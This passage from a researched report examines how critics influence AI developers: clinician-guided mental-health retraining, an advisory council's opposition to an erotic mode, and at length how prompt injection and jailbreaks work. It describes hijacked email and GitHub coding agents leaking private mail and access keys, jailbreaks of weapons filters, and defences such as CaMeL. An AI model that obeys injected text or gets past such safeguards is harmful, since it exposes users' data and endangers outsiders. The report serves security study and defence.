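METR had limited ability to challenge the thresholds because it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had asked it only whether they were clear, not whether they were right. It suggested, as a compromise, that developers show their current thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before each round of tests. Developers could then revise the thresholds as tests improve, but not after seeing the results. This seems a modest request, and it would have let outsiders check the claim that gpt-oss fell below the High threshold.

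### From clinicians' judgement to training

The gpt-oss reviewers changed a test, whereas the clinicians who worked with OpenAI in 2025 helped change what ChatGPT says to people in distress. The company was also under pressure at the time from families who had sued it over the suicides of teenagers who used ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work involving more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors. OpenAI's staff first wrote "taxonomies", which are detailed guides to recognising a kind of conversation, such as one that suggests mania or an exclusive attachment to the chatbot, and to telling good replies from bad ones. Outside clinicians then reviewed the definitions and corrected the staff's idea of the problem.

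The clinicians then wrote ideal answers to sample messages, analysed the model's replies and rated the safety of replies from different models. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The retrained model takes his fear seriously, tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests that he talk to a professional or someone he trusts. Finally, the staff used the guides in post-training and in automated tests, where another language model marks each reply. OpenAI released the retrained model on October 3, 2025. It hasn't said how many of the clinicians' answers went directly into training.

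This procedure turns a clinician's judgement into written rules that a machine can apply at a scale no clinic could manage. OpenAI measured the result in three ways:

| Kind of conversation | Fall in undesired replies in real use (OpenAI's estimate) | Replies that met the guides in automated tests, August version and October version | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o (clinicians' ratings) |
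|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 27%, then 92% | 39% (677 replies) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77%, then 91% | 52% (630 replies) |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | about 80% | 50%, then 97% | 42% (507 replies) |

All of these numbers come from OpenAI or from clinicians it had engaged. The automated scores look the most impressive but probably deserve the least weight. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly. Staff had also trained the October version towards the same guides that the automated grader used. The gains on two older self-harm tests were smaller, from 87.4% to 93.3% and from 80.5% to 89.0%. OpenAI itself says that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

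The clinicians' ratings are closer to independent judgement, but the clinicians compared the October model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. Some of the improvement they saw may have arrived with GPT-5 in August, before the update. After a 39% fall, about six in ten of the undesired replies also remained, though OpenAI had picked these conversations for their difficulty.

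The clinicians didn't always agree with each other, either. Two clinicians judging whether a reply was desirable reached the same conclusion 71% to 77% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, as it would be with coin tosses, theirs was only 42% to 54% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Such disagreement is normal among experts, but it limits what a score of 92% can mean, because the score measures agreement with a written guide and a second clinician would have contradicted the first on roughly a quarter of replies.

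Only OpenAI can check the estimates for real use, because nobody else can see the conversations, which are also rare and therefore hard to count. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It warned that small differences in method can change such figures a lot. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Of those, 0.15% would be about 1.35 million people a week, so even a low rate of bad replies affects many of them.

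### Tests by outsiders since October 2025

No outside group appears to have repeated the comparison between the August and October versions. Outside tests of other ChatGPT versions have produced less favorable results. A Sword Health researcher, posting on a technology forum as RicardoRei, described a benchmark that simulates whole conversations between a patient and a clinician. Twelve leading models, including GPT-5, averaged below 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, and did worse when symptoms were severe or conversations were long. Sword Health builds its own mental-health models, so it has a commercial interest in this result, and the researcher did not specify which version of GPT-5 it used.

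Academic groups have since built tests that use clinicians' ratings. *K-Bench* (2026) covers high-risk mental-health conversations. Kivira Health partly funded it, and the company's staff helped to write it. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) is a selection of mental-health cases from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions with marking criteria. *HealthBench-Psych* warns against reading any score as evidence that a model is safe for mental-health support, because the scores measure how well replies to fixed conversations match a marking scheme. The same warning applies to OpenAI's figures.

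The best outside test so far is of ChatGPT for Teens, a version with tighter limits that OpenAI launched in August 2026. The model shouldn't call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*. At the launch, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a child-safety nonprofit, said OpenAI had made important commitments but needed to produce evidence that they worked (24tv.ua, *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения*). In October Common Sense Media published its own tests, in which the chatbot failed in five key areas, and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reported that the guardrails were not working as OpenAI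 had promised.

If the tests are sound, the protections OpenAI adopted were not effective, though child-safety groups broadly welcomed them. This doesn't show that the October 2025 update failed, because the teen version is a later product with its own rules. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT coaches users to harm themselves and reinforces delusions, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

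An improvement can also shrink in a later version. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT accounts, to give shorter and less flattering answers. OpenAI had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained about flattery. After the new update, the model's score on OpenAI's MentalHealthBench fell from 51.73 to 48.68, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). The fall is probably real, because it is roughly three times the standard error, a measure of how much a score varies by chance, which was about 0.97 points. This test was different from the ones used in 2025, so it doesn't show whether the earlier gains have gone. The result does suggest that repairing one fault can make another worse, and that a developer can measure the loss, publish it and release the update anyway.

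### The Expert Council and the erotic mode

The clinicians' advice pointed the same way as OpenAI's wish to avoid harm and lawsuits. OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI has had to oppose something the company wanted. OpenAI announced the council on October 14, 2025, with members from psychology, psychiatry and research on how people use computers. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's role as advising, posing questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI, and adds: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." Before it formed the council, OpenAI had consulted some members about parental controls. Their advice helped OpenAI decide which controls to build first and influenced the tone of the messages parents receive when a teenager seems to be in distress. If the company's account is accurate, this counts as adoption, though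 the advice was easy to follow.

Hours after introducing the council, chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversation for adults. His staff had no warning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Altman has suggested that the feature would increase growth and revenue.

The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, which the Hindustan Times republished as *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. Council members had already expressed strong reservations. In January 2026 OpenAI told them that it was going ahead anyway, and they unanimously opposed the decision. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to gain access. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after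 forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI's age-estimation system had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would let in about 12 million of them.

OpenAI's spokeswoman told the newspaper that the company planned to allow erotic text but not erotic images, voice or video. She said its age estimates were about as good as the rest of the industry's, though never foolproof. She also said the company trained its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and had a plan to monitor long-term effects.

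OpenAI had first promised the mode for December 2025. In early March 2026 it postponed the launch again, saying that other products came first but that it still planned to release the mode eventually. Later that month it put the mode on hold indefinitely. According to an AFP report in The Star, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), the company said it wanted long-term research into the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that in September the mode still had no launch date and the existing restrictions still applied.

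ChatGPT users are, for now, in the position the council wanted. Whether OpenAI adopted the council's criticism depends on why it shelved the adult mode, and the evidence mostly suggests other reasons. The council objected unanimously in January, and the company didn't change course. AFP, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that some staff doubted the product suited OpenAI's mission and some investors thought the risk to its reputation too great for the likely profit. Their resistance was reportedly decisive, according to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had trouble retraining models that had learned to avoid erotica and keeping illegal material out of the results. OpenAI dropped its Sora video app in the same week, so it may have shelved the mode partly to cut side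 projects.

The council plausibly had some influence, however. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* lists the advisers alongside investors and employees, and the reason OpenAI gave in March, uncertainty about emotional attachment, is close to what the council had warned about in January. Employees may have drawn on the council's arguments, or investors may have worried more once the dispute became public. None of this shows that OpenAI would have gone ahead without the council.

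A delay also differs from a decision not to proceed because it can end without notice, though it protects people completely while it lasts. The delay would count as adoption if OpenAI tied the launch to the council's objections. For example, it could commit not to launch until its age estimates let through fewer than a stated share of minors and research showed that the mode didn't make users more dependent. OpenAI's promise of research partly does this, but the company has apparently not said what finding would satisfy it, who will do the research, or whether the council will see the results before the company decides.

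## What security researchers count as a vulnerability, and when developers agree

OpenAI's advisers could warn that an erotic mode would make some users dependent on a chatbot, but they could not show this before anybody had used the feature. Security researchers are usually in a stronger position because they can demonstrate a fault to the company that has to fix it. They also define a vulnerability fairly exactly, and anyone who reports one has to say which security rule an attacker can break and show that the attack works.

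Developers rarely dispute this definition for weaknesses in ordinary software, such as a login page, but they often dispute whether a weakness in how a trained model responds to text is a vulnerability.

### Five ways an email assistant can go wrong

Suppose that Anna has an AI agent that can read her inbox and send messages for her. A security researcher would sort its possible failures roughly like this:

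| Fault | What happens | Who causes it | Does it break a security rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerability | A bug in the login page lets a stranger open Anna's inbox | An attacker | Yes |
| Prompt injection | A stranger sends Anna a message with instructions hidden in it, and the assistant follows them | An attacker, through Anna's own assistant | It depends on what the assistant then does |
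| Jailbreak | Anna words a request so that the assistant writes a scam letter its developer trained it to refuse | The user | It breaks the developer's content rules, but usually exposes nobody's data |
| Hallucination | The assistant gives Anna a meeting date that appears in none of her messages | Nobody | No |
| Abuse | Anna has the assistant write hundreds of polite messages to pester a former colleague | The user | No, because she is using it as designed |

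In a jailbreak the user works against the developer, while in a prompt injection a third party works against the user. People often confuse the two because both rely on cleverly worded text. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) draws a similar distinction, treating a fault as a safety problem if everyone involved means well and a security problem if somebody doesn't. Rescorla admits that the distinction isn't always clear. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, so honest users learn to push back, and a successful attempt can look just like a jailbreak.

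Security rules define a vulnerability by its result, so prompt injection, which is a method, doesn't always count as one. In 2025 a researcher found hidden text in 18 scientific papers, some of it ordering any AI reviewer to give a positive review. This was dishonest prompt injection, but it didn't expose anyone's data. If an AI assistant follows a hidden order to send the user's mail to a stranger, though, the stranger can read private data, which meets the old definition of a vulnerability.

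The attack works because the model receives Anna's request and the stranger's message in a single stream of text. In Rescorla's account, when Anna asks for a summary of today's mail, the agent's harness sends her words to the model along with a list of tools. The model calls the tool that reads mail, and the harness runs it and returns the messages. Markers separate her request from the messages, but the model has only been trained to observe them and sometimes fails to. If it treats the stranger's sentence as a request, it calls the tool that sends mail, and the harness can run that too without telling Anna.

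The security firm Radware found a similar weakness in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that left users' Gmail data exposed, and OpenAI fixed it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left Gmail Data Vulnerable*, which relayed a Bloomberg report from September 2025.

### Why a trained model is hard to patch

Software companies have a settled routine for ordinary security bugs. A researcher reports the bug privately, and engineers reproduce it, find the faulty code and release a corrected version. The company then publishes an advisory, and the bug usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Companies run scanning programs that compare their software with the catalogue and warn them about old versions.

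A fault in a trained model complicates every step of this routine. Engineers may not be able to reproduce it, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. They can't trace it to faulty lines of code, because the behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted together. They can train the model against the reported attack, but other wordings may still work. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, customers have no old version to replace, so an advisory can seem pointless.

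Attackers can try again after a partial repair, so an error rate that would be excellent in a translation tool is poor in a security defense. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, now an older model. Prompt injections against it in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time, so some test cases must have been much harder to break than others.

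### What 264 companies agree to hear about

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined which AI faults companies invite outsiders to report. The University of Edinburgh researchers identified 264 vendors from the market-research firm Gartner's lists of AI products in nine categories, after merging duplicates. The vendors ranged from developers such as OpenAI and Google to firms that build applications on other companies' models. The researchers searched for each vendor's reporting policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They analysed the passages about AI and used web archives to see when each policy had changed. Their data run to August 2025.

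They found no reporting channel for 96 vendors, or 36%. Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the rest offered little more than a contact address. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI faults in their policies. These vendors were more likely than the others to offer some form of safe harbour (67% against 18%).

The policies that name a fault show which ones vendors recognise:

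| Fault | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Piao and colleagues also give 17% for hallucination, but their counts work out to 14%. All these percentages are based on small numbers. The 71% for prompt injection is 10 of 14 policies, so fewer than one in 25 of the 264 vendors had said in writing that they wanted reports of it.

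The order of the table is more informative than the percentages. Vendors accept a fault when it can be described as a broken security rule, whatever the technique, and tend to exclude it when it concerns what the model says. Model extraction is a telling case because it puts the vendor's own property at risk. When vendors gave reasons for an exclusion, eight said that the fault had no demonstrable security impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, and five that such faults can't be reproduced reliably. OpenAI argued that model faults are a poor fit for bounties because they are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", although it ran the $500,000 contest for faults in its gpt-oss models in the same period.

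Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 proactive. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and explain what they want. Another 29 add AI products or faults to an existing list, and the last eight, including OpenAI, send AI problems to a separate form or address and don't pay for the reports. The 115 silent vendors have a channel but don't mention AI. Some accept AI reports anyway, as the coding tool Cursor did when it patched a prompt injection fault. Piao and colleagues label the remaining 103 restrictive, which seems harsh, since only seven of them refuse AI reports outright. The other 96 have no channel for any kind of fault, and a young company without a security contact is more likely careless than hostile.

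The policies also came late. Researchers were asking whether machine learning could be secure in 2006, and published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor in the study clearly accepted reports of it until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The lag appears much shorter for prompt injection, but that is because Piao and colleagues give a doubtful date of 2020 for a note on it by the software company Asana. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the programmer Simon Willison didn't name the attack until 2022, so the archive may have given the wrong date. Piao and colleagues also warn that a late policy doesn't prove neglect, since a vendor may already have been fixing such faults under its general rules.

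The widest gap is between vendors' policies and public complaints. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents that Piao and colleagues took from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about them. The database draws heavily on press coverage, so it probably overcounts the kinds of harm that reporters notice. Even so, someone who finds a chatbot repeating a slander usually can't report it through the vendor's bounty page.

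### Whether abuse is inherent to the product

The Edinburgh paper takes its title from Google, which explained that it handles abuse risks through a separate programme because they are often inherent to a product's features. The argument is roughly that abuse is not a vulnerability, because a vulnerability is something a company can remove while keeping the product. On this view, the ability to write a persuasive letter helps fundraisers and fraudsters equally, so a company can't remove the fraud and keep the letters.

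For plain abuse this is hard to dispute. Piao and colleagues compare it to a spell-checker, and nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the grammar in a threatening letter. A company might still watch for Anna's hundreds of messages and suspend her account, but it would be policing a customer, with nothing in the product to repair.

The argument is weaker for jailbreaks. Google excluded them partly because a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session", and partly because preventing them entirely might be infeasible. A jailbreaker normally sees nobody else's data, but a jailbreak that yields help with a biological weapon puts people outside the session at risk. And a developer can make jailbreaks rarer and harder without eliminating them, which is why Anthropic has paid for reports of universal jailbreaks, those that work on many forbidden requests.

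The argument mostly fails for prompt injection. The model's tendency to follow stray instructions may well be inherent for now, but the damage depends on what the developer allows the model to do. Rescorla describes the best current practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the harm it can cause. If an assistant can read Anna's mail but can't send any, an injected instruction might make it write a misleading summary, but can't make it forward her inbox.

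When a company calls a risk inherent, it often means that it could remove the risk only by giving up some of what makes the product useful. Willison, who keeps a running record of such cases, described one from July 2026. Researchers had found that a malicious website could get Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through the links it followed. Anthropic fixed this by stopping its web-reading tool from following links on the pages it fetched, according to Willison (2026). The company paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem itself.

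### Separating commands from text

Security engineers faced this kind of problem in the 2000s, when many websites pasted whatever a visitor typed straight into a database command. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor could type a piece of command and the database would run it. Narisetty and colleagues sum up the history as "detection lost and structure won". Filters that looked for suspicious input kept missing some of it. Parameterised queries worked because the programmer fixes the structure of the command first, and the database then treats anything the visitor types purely as data.

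The same fix doesn't carry over directly, because database commands follow a formal grammar that English lacks. A database can identify which words are commands, while a model has learned to respond to instructions wherever they appear. Detection hasn't worked well either. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study that attacked twelve published defences, most of which had been reported to allow almost no successful attacks. Attackers who knew how each defence worked beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

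Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, puts the separation outside the model instead. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works in a way that fits Anna's assistant well. Suppose Anna asks her assistant to find the meeting notes in today's mail and send them to Ben.

1. A planning model sees only Anna's request. It writes a short program that fetches the mail, extracts the notes, finds Ben's address and sends him the notes.
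2. A second, quarantined model reads the messages. It has no tools, and can only return a piece of information in a set form, such as the text of the notes or an email address.
3. An ordinary program runs the plan. It attaches a label to every piece of information, recording where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, a rule written in normal code checks the labels and allows the action or refuses it.

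A hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox now fails, because the planning model never reads it and the quarantined model can't carry it out. A subtler attacker might write that Ben has changed his address. If the plan looks for the address in the mail, the quarantined model could return the attacker's address, and the plan would send the notes to the wrong person even though its steps hadn't changed. The labels guard against this by showing that the address came from an untrusted message, so a rule can block the sending.

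On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents under attack, CaMeL stopped every attack of the kind it was built to stop, but it completed only 77% of tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent. It also read and wrote nearly three times as much text, which customers would pay for. Losing about one in twelve of the tasks an agent could otherwise do seems worthwhile when the agent handles somebody's bank account, but perhaps not when it sorts newsletters.

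CaMeL also leaves some problems unsolved. If the malicious message contains false meeting notes, Ben will receive them. Anna could paste a stranger's text into her own request, where the system would trust it. CaMeL's developers themselves showed that information can leak through what the program does as well as through what it sends. And because each rule looks at only one action, it is hard to write one about a whole task, such as requiring that the agent close every security ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the complete plan before anything runs, which also avoids running half of a task that was bound to fail.

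No one has tested these designs as hard as the filters that failed. Narisetty and colleagues tried to do so with Progent, a similar system that checks each action against rules. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used one small, weak model and one style of attack, so they treat the result as encouraging but not conclusive. *LivePI* (2026) reports a two-layer defence that stopped every attack in its tests and had little effect on 123 ordinary tasks. However, its developers had written seven of the rules for risks in their own test settings, such as access to a cryptocurrency wallet, so they knew roughly what to guard against.

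### What the large developers have built in

The large developers have so far relied mainly on training, filters and tighter permissions. OpenAI's security update to Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, included a model trained on attacks and stronger safeguards around it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*. OpenAI wrote at the time that prompt injection "remains an open challenge" and that it expected to work on the problem for years. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes improved filters against jailbreaks and concedes that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences against them.

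Many companies also run agents in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer, but this gives only partial protection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox lets an assistant send email, a hijacked assistant can still put private data into a plausible message. CaMeL checks what the assistant sends through the channels the sandbox allows.

Microsoft recommends a simpler design rule, the "Rule of Two". An automated agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, accessing secrets, and changing things or communicating with the outside. An ordinary email assistant has all three, so its developer would have to remove one, most obviously by making the user press "send". Security researchers ask for changes like this, but product managers resist them because sending mail unprompted is much of the assistant's appeal.

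### Faults that developers fixed quickly

In 2025 the two largest American developers published accounts of testing by government institutes, and both describe criticism that led to quick changes. In the clearest case, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking of the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

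The other institute, the UK AI Security Institute, began looking in May 2025 for universal jailbreaks of the filters that stop ChatGPT from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave the institute's testers unreleased versions of the filters, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the monitoring models. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. The institute filed more than a dozen reports, and OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforces its policies, and to others by retraining its classifiers. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings.

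Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its own jailbreak filters. Government testers found that certain false annotations in a text could get it past the filters, and Anthropic patched this. Another of their attacks disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned the filters' whole architecture instead of blocking only that attack. Anthropic doesn't say how long the repairs took or which institute found which fault.

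Both accounts come from the developers, who had good reason to publicise a partnership that went well. Neither gives before-and-after figures, so the only evidence that the fixes worked is OpenAI's report of the institute's opinion and Anthropic's own statement. The one-day repair is still believable, because much of that attack relied on conventional software flaws that engineers know how to fix. ChatGPT Agent also runs on OpenAI's servers, so a single fix reached every user at once. The jailbreak work took months and made attacks harder but did not end them.

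### Bounties without public notices

The dispute over coding agents also began with a working attack, but the repair would have taken more work and the developers did not control every copy. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Its Actions service runs jobs automatically when something happens in a project, such as an outsider proposing a change. Programmers have put AI agents into these jobs to review code or answer requests. The agents read text that any stranger can write, and they run on machines that often hold passwords and access keys.

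The security engineer Aonan Guan found that a stranger's text could make three such agents reveal those keys: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, researchers from Johns Hopkins University, helped him test the idea beyond Claude. All three companies confirmed the findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

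Guan reported the Claude fault in October 2025. When Anthropic asked whether the method could also steal credentials, he showed that it could. The company raised its own severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, which is critical, and paid him $100 in November. It blocked one command used in the attack and warned in its documentation that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted contributions (Lyons 2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, The Register). Google paid $1,337 and added instructions telling its model to be more careful. GitHub first called the problem a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026 while classifying it as a known architectural limitation.

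None of the three companies published an advisory or requested a CVE number, which was Guan's main complaint when he went public in April 2026. He told Lyons that some users were certainly still running a vulnerable version. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* explains that scanning programs rely on the public CVE catalogue, so they would not warn those users. The companies did not answer Lyons's questions, so this account of their side relies on their replies to the researchers.

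The strongest argument for the companies is that they had nothing to announce. An advisory normally tells users which version is safe, and no version is safe if the weakness comes from the design. According to ThreatCluster, which reposted Guan's write-up, Anthropic had told him that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". On this view, he had shown that the tool lacked a protection Anthropic never promised.

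That defence is weak, at least for Anthropic. The company changed the code, so an older, weaker version existed. It also had useful advice to give, because its updated documentation recommends that a project's maintainer approve outsiders' contributions before the tool runs. People who had already installed the tool had little reason to reread that page, and advisories are meant to reach them. Anthropic itself rated the fault near the top of the scale. The claim that no procedure exists for AI faults is only partly true, because by early 2026 another Anthropic tool had three CVE numbers for weaknesses that attackers could exploit through malicious text.

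The companies heard Guan, answered him and adopted changes, which covers three of the four stages, but it is doubtful that the changes were effective. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's new instructions left its agent with the same tools as before, and that the attack on Claude should still work in principle with different details. The claim about Claude is an expert's prediction, because he hadn't tried to break Anthropic's fix completely. Microsoft's researchers later gave it some support. They had seen real attempts at prompt injection in public projects, and on April 29 they reported another way to extract keys from a related tool, the Claude Code GitHub Action. Anthropic had sandboxed one of that agent's tools but not another that could read files. It blocked access to the sensitive files on May 5.

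The way Microsoft found this weakness is also relevant to whether automated testing can replace outside specialists. The researchers first had a leading AI model search for faults on its own, and it found nothing usable in an hour. They then gave the model the source code, directed its search and checked its ideas, and together they found the weakness. One hour is a short trial, and models have improved since the spring, but the specialists clearly made a difference here.

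Practice had changed somewhat by the summer, when Anthropic handled a prompt-injection fault through the ordinary routine for software. On June 13 it published an advisory about a leak in Claude Code that depended on an attacker getting malicious text in front of the agent, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316*. In the advisory, which GitLab reproduces, Anthropic thanks the security firm Novee for the report and tells people who update by hand to install the latest version. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the entry in the public catalogue, lists the version that contains the fix.

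Novee presented its wider findings at the Black Hat security conference in August. It had attacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI running with default settings in the companies' own GitHub projects. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Google rated its flaw 10.0, the maximum, and changed what its agent trusts when nobody is supervising it, even though this broke some customers' set-ups. OpenAI separated the stages of its own automated work and documented that one of the agent's instruction files could contain hostile text. Customers who had copied the older set-up may still be exposed.

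Google's change is the most convincing of these because it altered the agent's permissions despite a drawback. Nobody has shown that Guan's complaint caused the change, and Novee's demonstration against the companies' own projects might alone have prompted it.

### What AI red teaming left behind

The weaknesses in the GitHub agents were mostly in the systems around the models. Underhill reports that the Novee researchers blamed assumptions about trust hidden in the agents' harnesses. A tester who only prompted Claude and recorded its refusals would probably have missed these weaknesses.

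*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that this kind of narrow testing has become normal. Military red teams, which go back to Prussian war games, questioned a plan's assumptions as well as its defences. Security teams kept much of that breadth, testing whether staff will hold a door open for a stranger as well as whether a password is weak. According to the paper, AI developers adopted the term but concentrated on getting finished models to produce harmful output.

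Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to work at two levels. One would test the model much as developers do now. The other would follow the whole project through seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, and would include managers and lawyers as well as engineers. At the start, this team would ask whether the job needs AI at all, and during design it would look for problems where the parts connect. The researchers think red teaming is only for show unless someone tracks each finding and checks that the fix hasn't caused a new problem.

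The paper argues from history and does not measure how much the broader method would find. It also describes AI red teaming from early 2025 or before. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent that summer was broader, since the testers succeeded only by combining software flaws with a hijacked model. But the critique closely fits the GitHub agents. Guan advised their makers to give an agent only the tools and credentials its job requires, as one would with an employee. Someone could have raised this at the design stage, before there was a model to attack, by asking why a program that reads strangers' messages also needs credentials.

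## What journalists count as an accurate answer, and what developers changed

A journalist who complains about a chatbot has to show that a sentence doesn't match the article it supposedly came from, whereas a security researcher can demonstrate a working attack. The developer may well reply that the sentence was true, but that isn't enough for journalists, who also care how a claim is supported.

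The clearest statement of those standards for AI is EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). The EBU, or European Broadcasting Union, is an alliance of public broadcasters. It wrote the Toolkit with the BBC after journalists had tested four chatbots on questions about the news, and the tests supplied plenty of failures to illustrate each standard:

- Accuracy means that names, dates, numbers and quotations are right and up to date. On May 30, 2025, Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death.
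- Context means including the facts without which a reader would get the wrong idea. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. According to its source, scientists had enough data to study only 29 of those events, and climate change had intensified 25 of the 29. A reader would think the share was 11% when it was 86%.
- Opinions must be recognisable as opinions and belong to the right person. Copilot stated as a fact that NATO membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history", which was a politician's view from an interview.
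- Sourcing means that important claims have a source, that the source contains the claim, and that a reader can open it.

News organisations also correct their mistakes in public, and EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the report on the tests, calls for similar accountability from AI companies. Public correction is difficult for a chatbot because each user gets a separate answer. In autumn 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that Microsoft's Copilot and two Google products repeated a false accusation against a Texas candidate. According to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*, Microsoft explained that reliable information had been scarce at first and that Copilot later labelled the claim as fabricated. People who had asked earlier presumably never learned that the answer had changed.

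### A true answer with the wrong source

A tester at the German broadcaster ZDF asked Copilot how the 2025 Los Angeles fires started. Copilot said that climate change had significantly increased the risk of fire in the region, and cited "an analysis by ZDFheute", ZDF's news service. The claim may well be true, but ZDF had made no such analysis. Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London, had made the claim.

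Readers who tried to check the claim would therefore look for an analysis that doesn't exist. Others would think that a broadcaster with a duty of impartiality had taken a position, and would never learn that the claim came from a scientist with relevant expertise. A test of only whether the sentence was true would count Copilot's answer as correct.

Journalists can take this standard too far. When a tester at the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, Gemini gave no link and added that such a widely known fact didn't need one. The EBU counted this against Gemini, although few newspapers would cite a source for that fact either. The EBU argues that chatbots need a stricter standard because no editor reads an answer before the user does, so the user has to be able to check it.

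According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, a 2026 survey found that 4% of people always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% from a search engine. Links still help the few who check the source, and those people are the most likely to report a mistake.

### The BBC's first test

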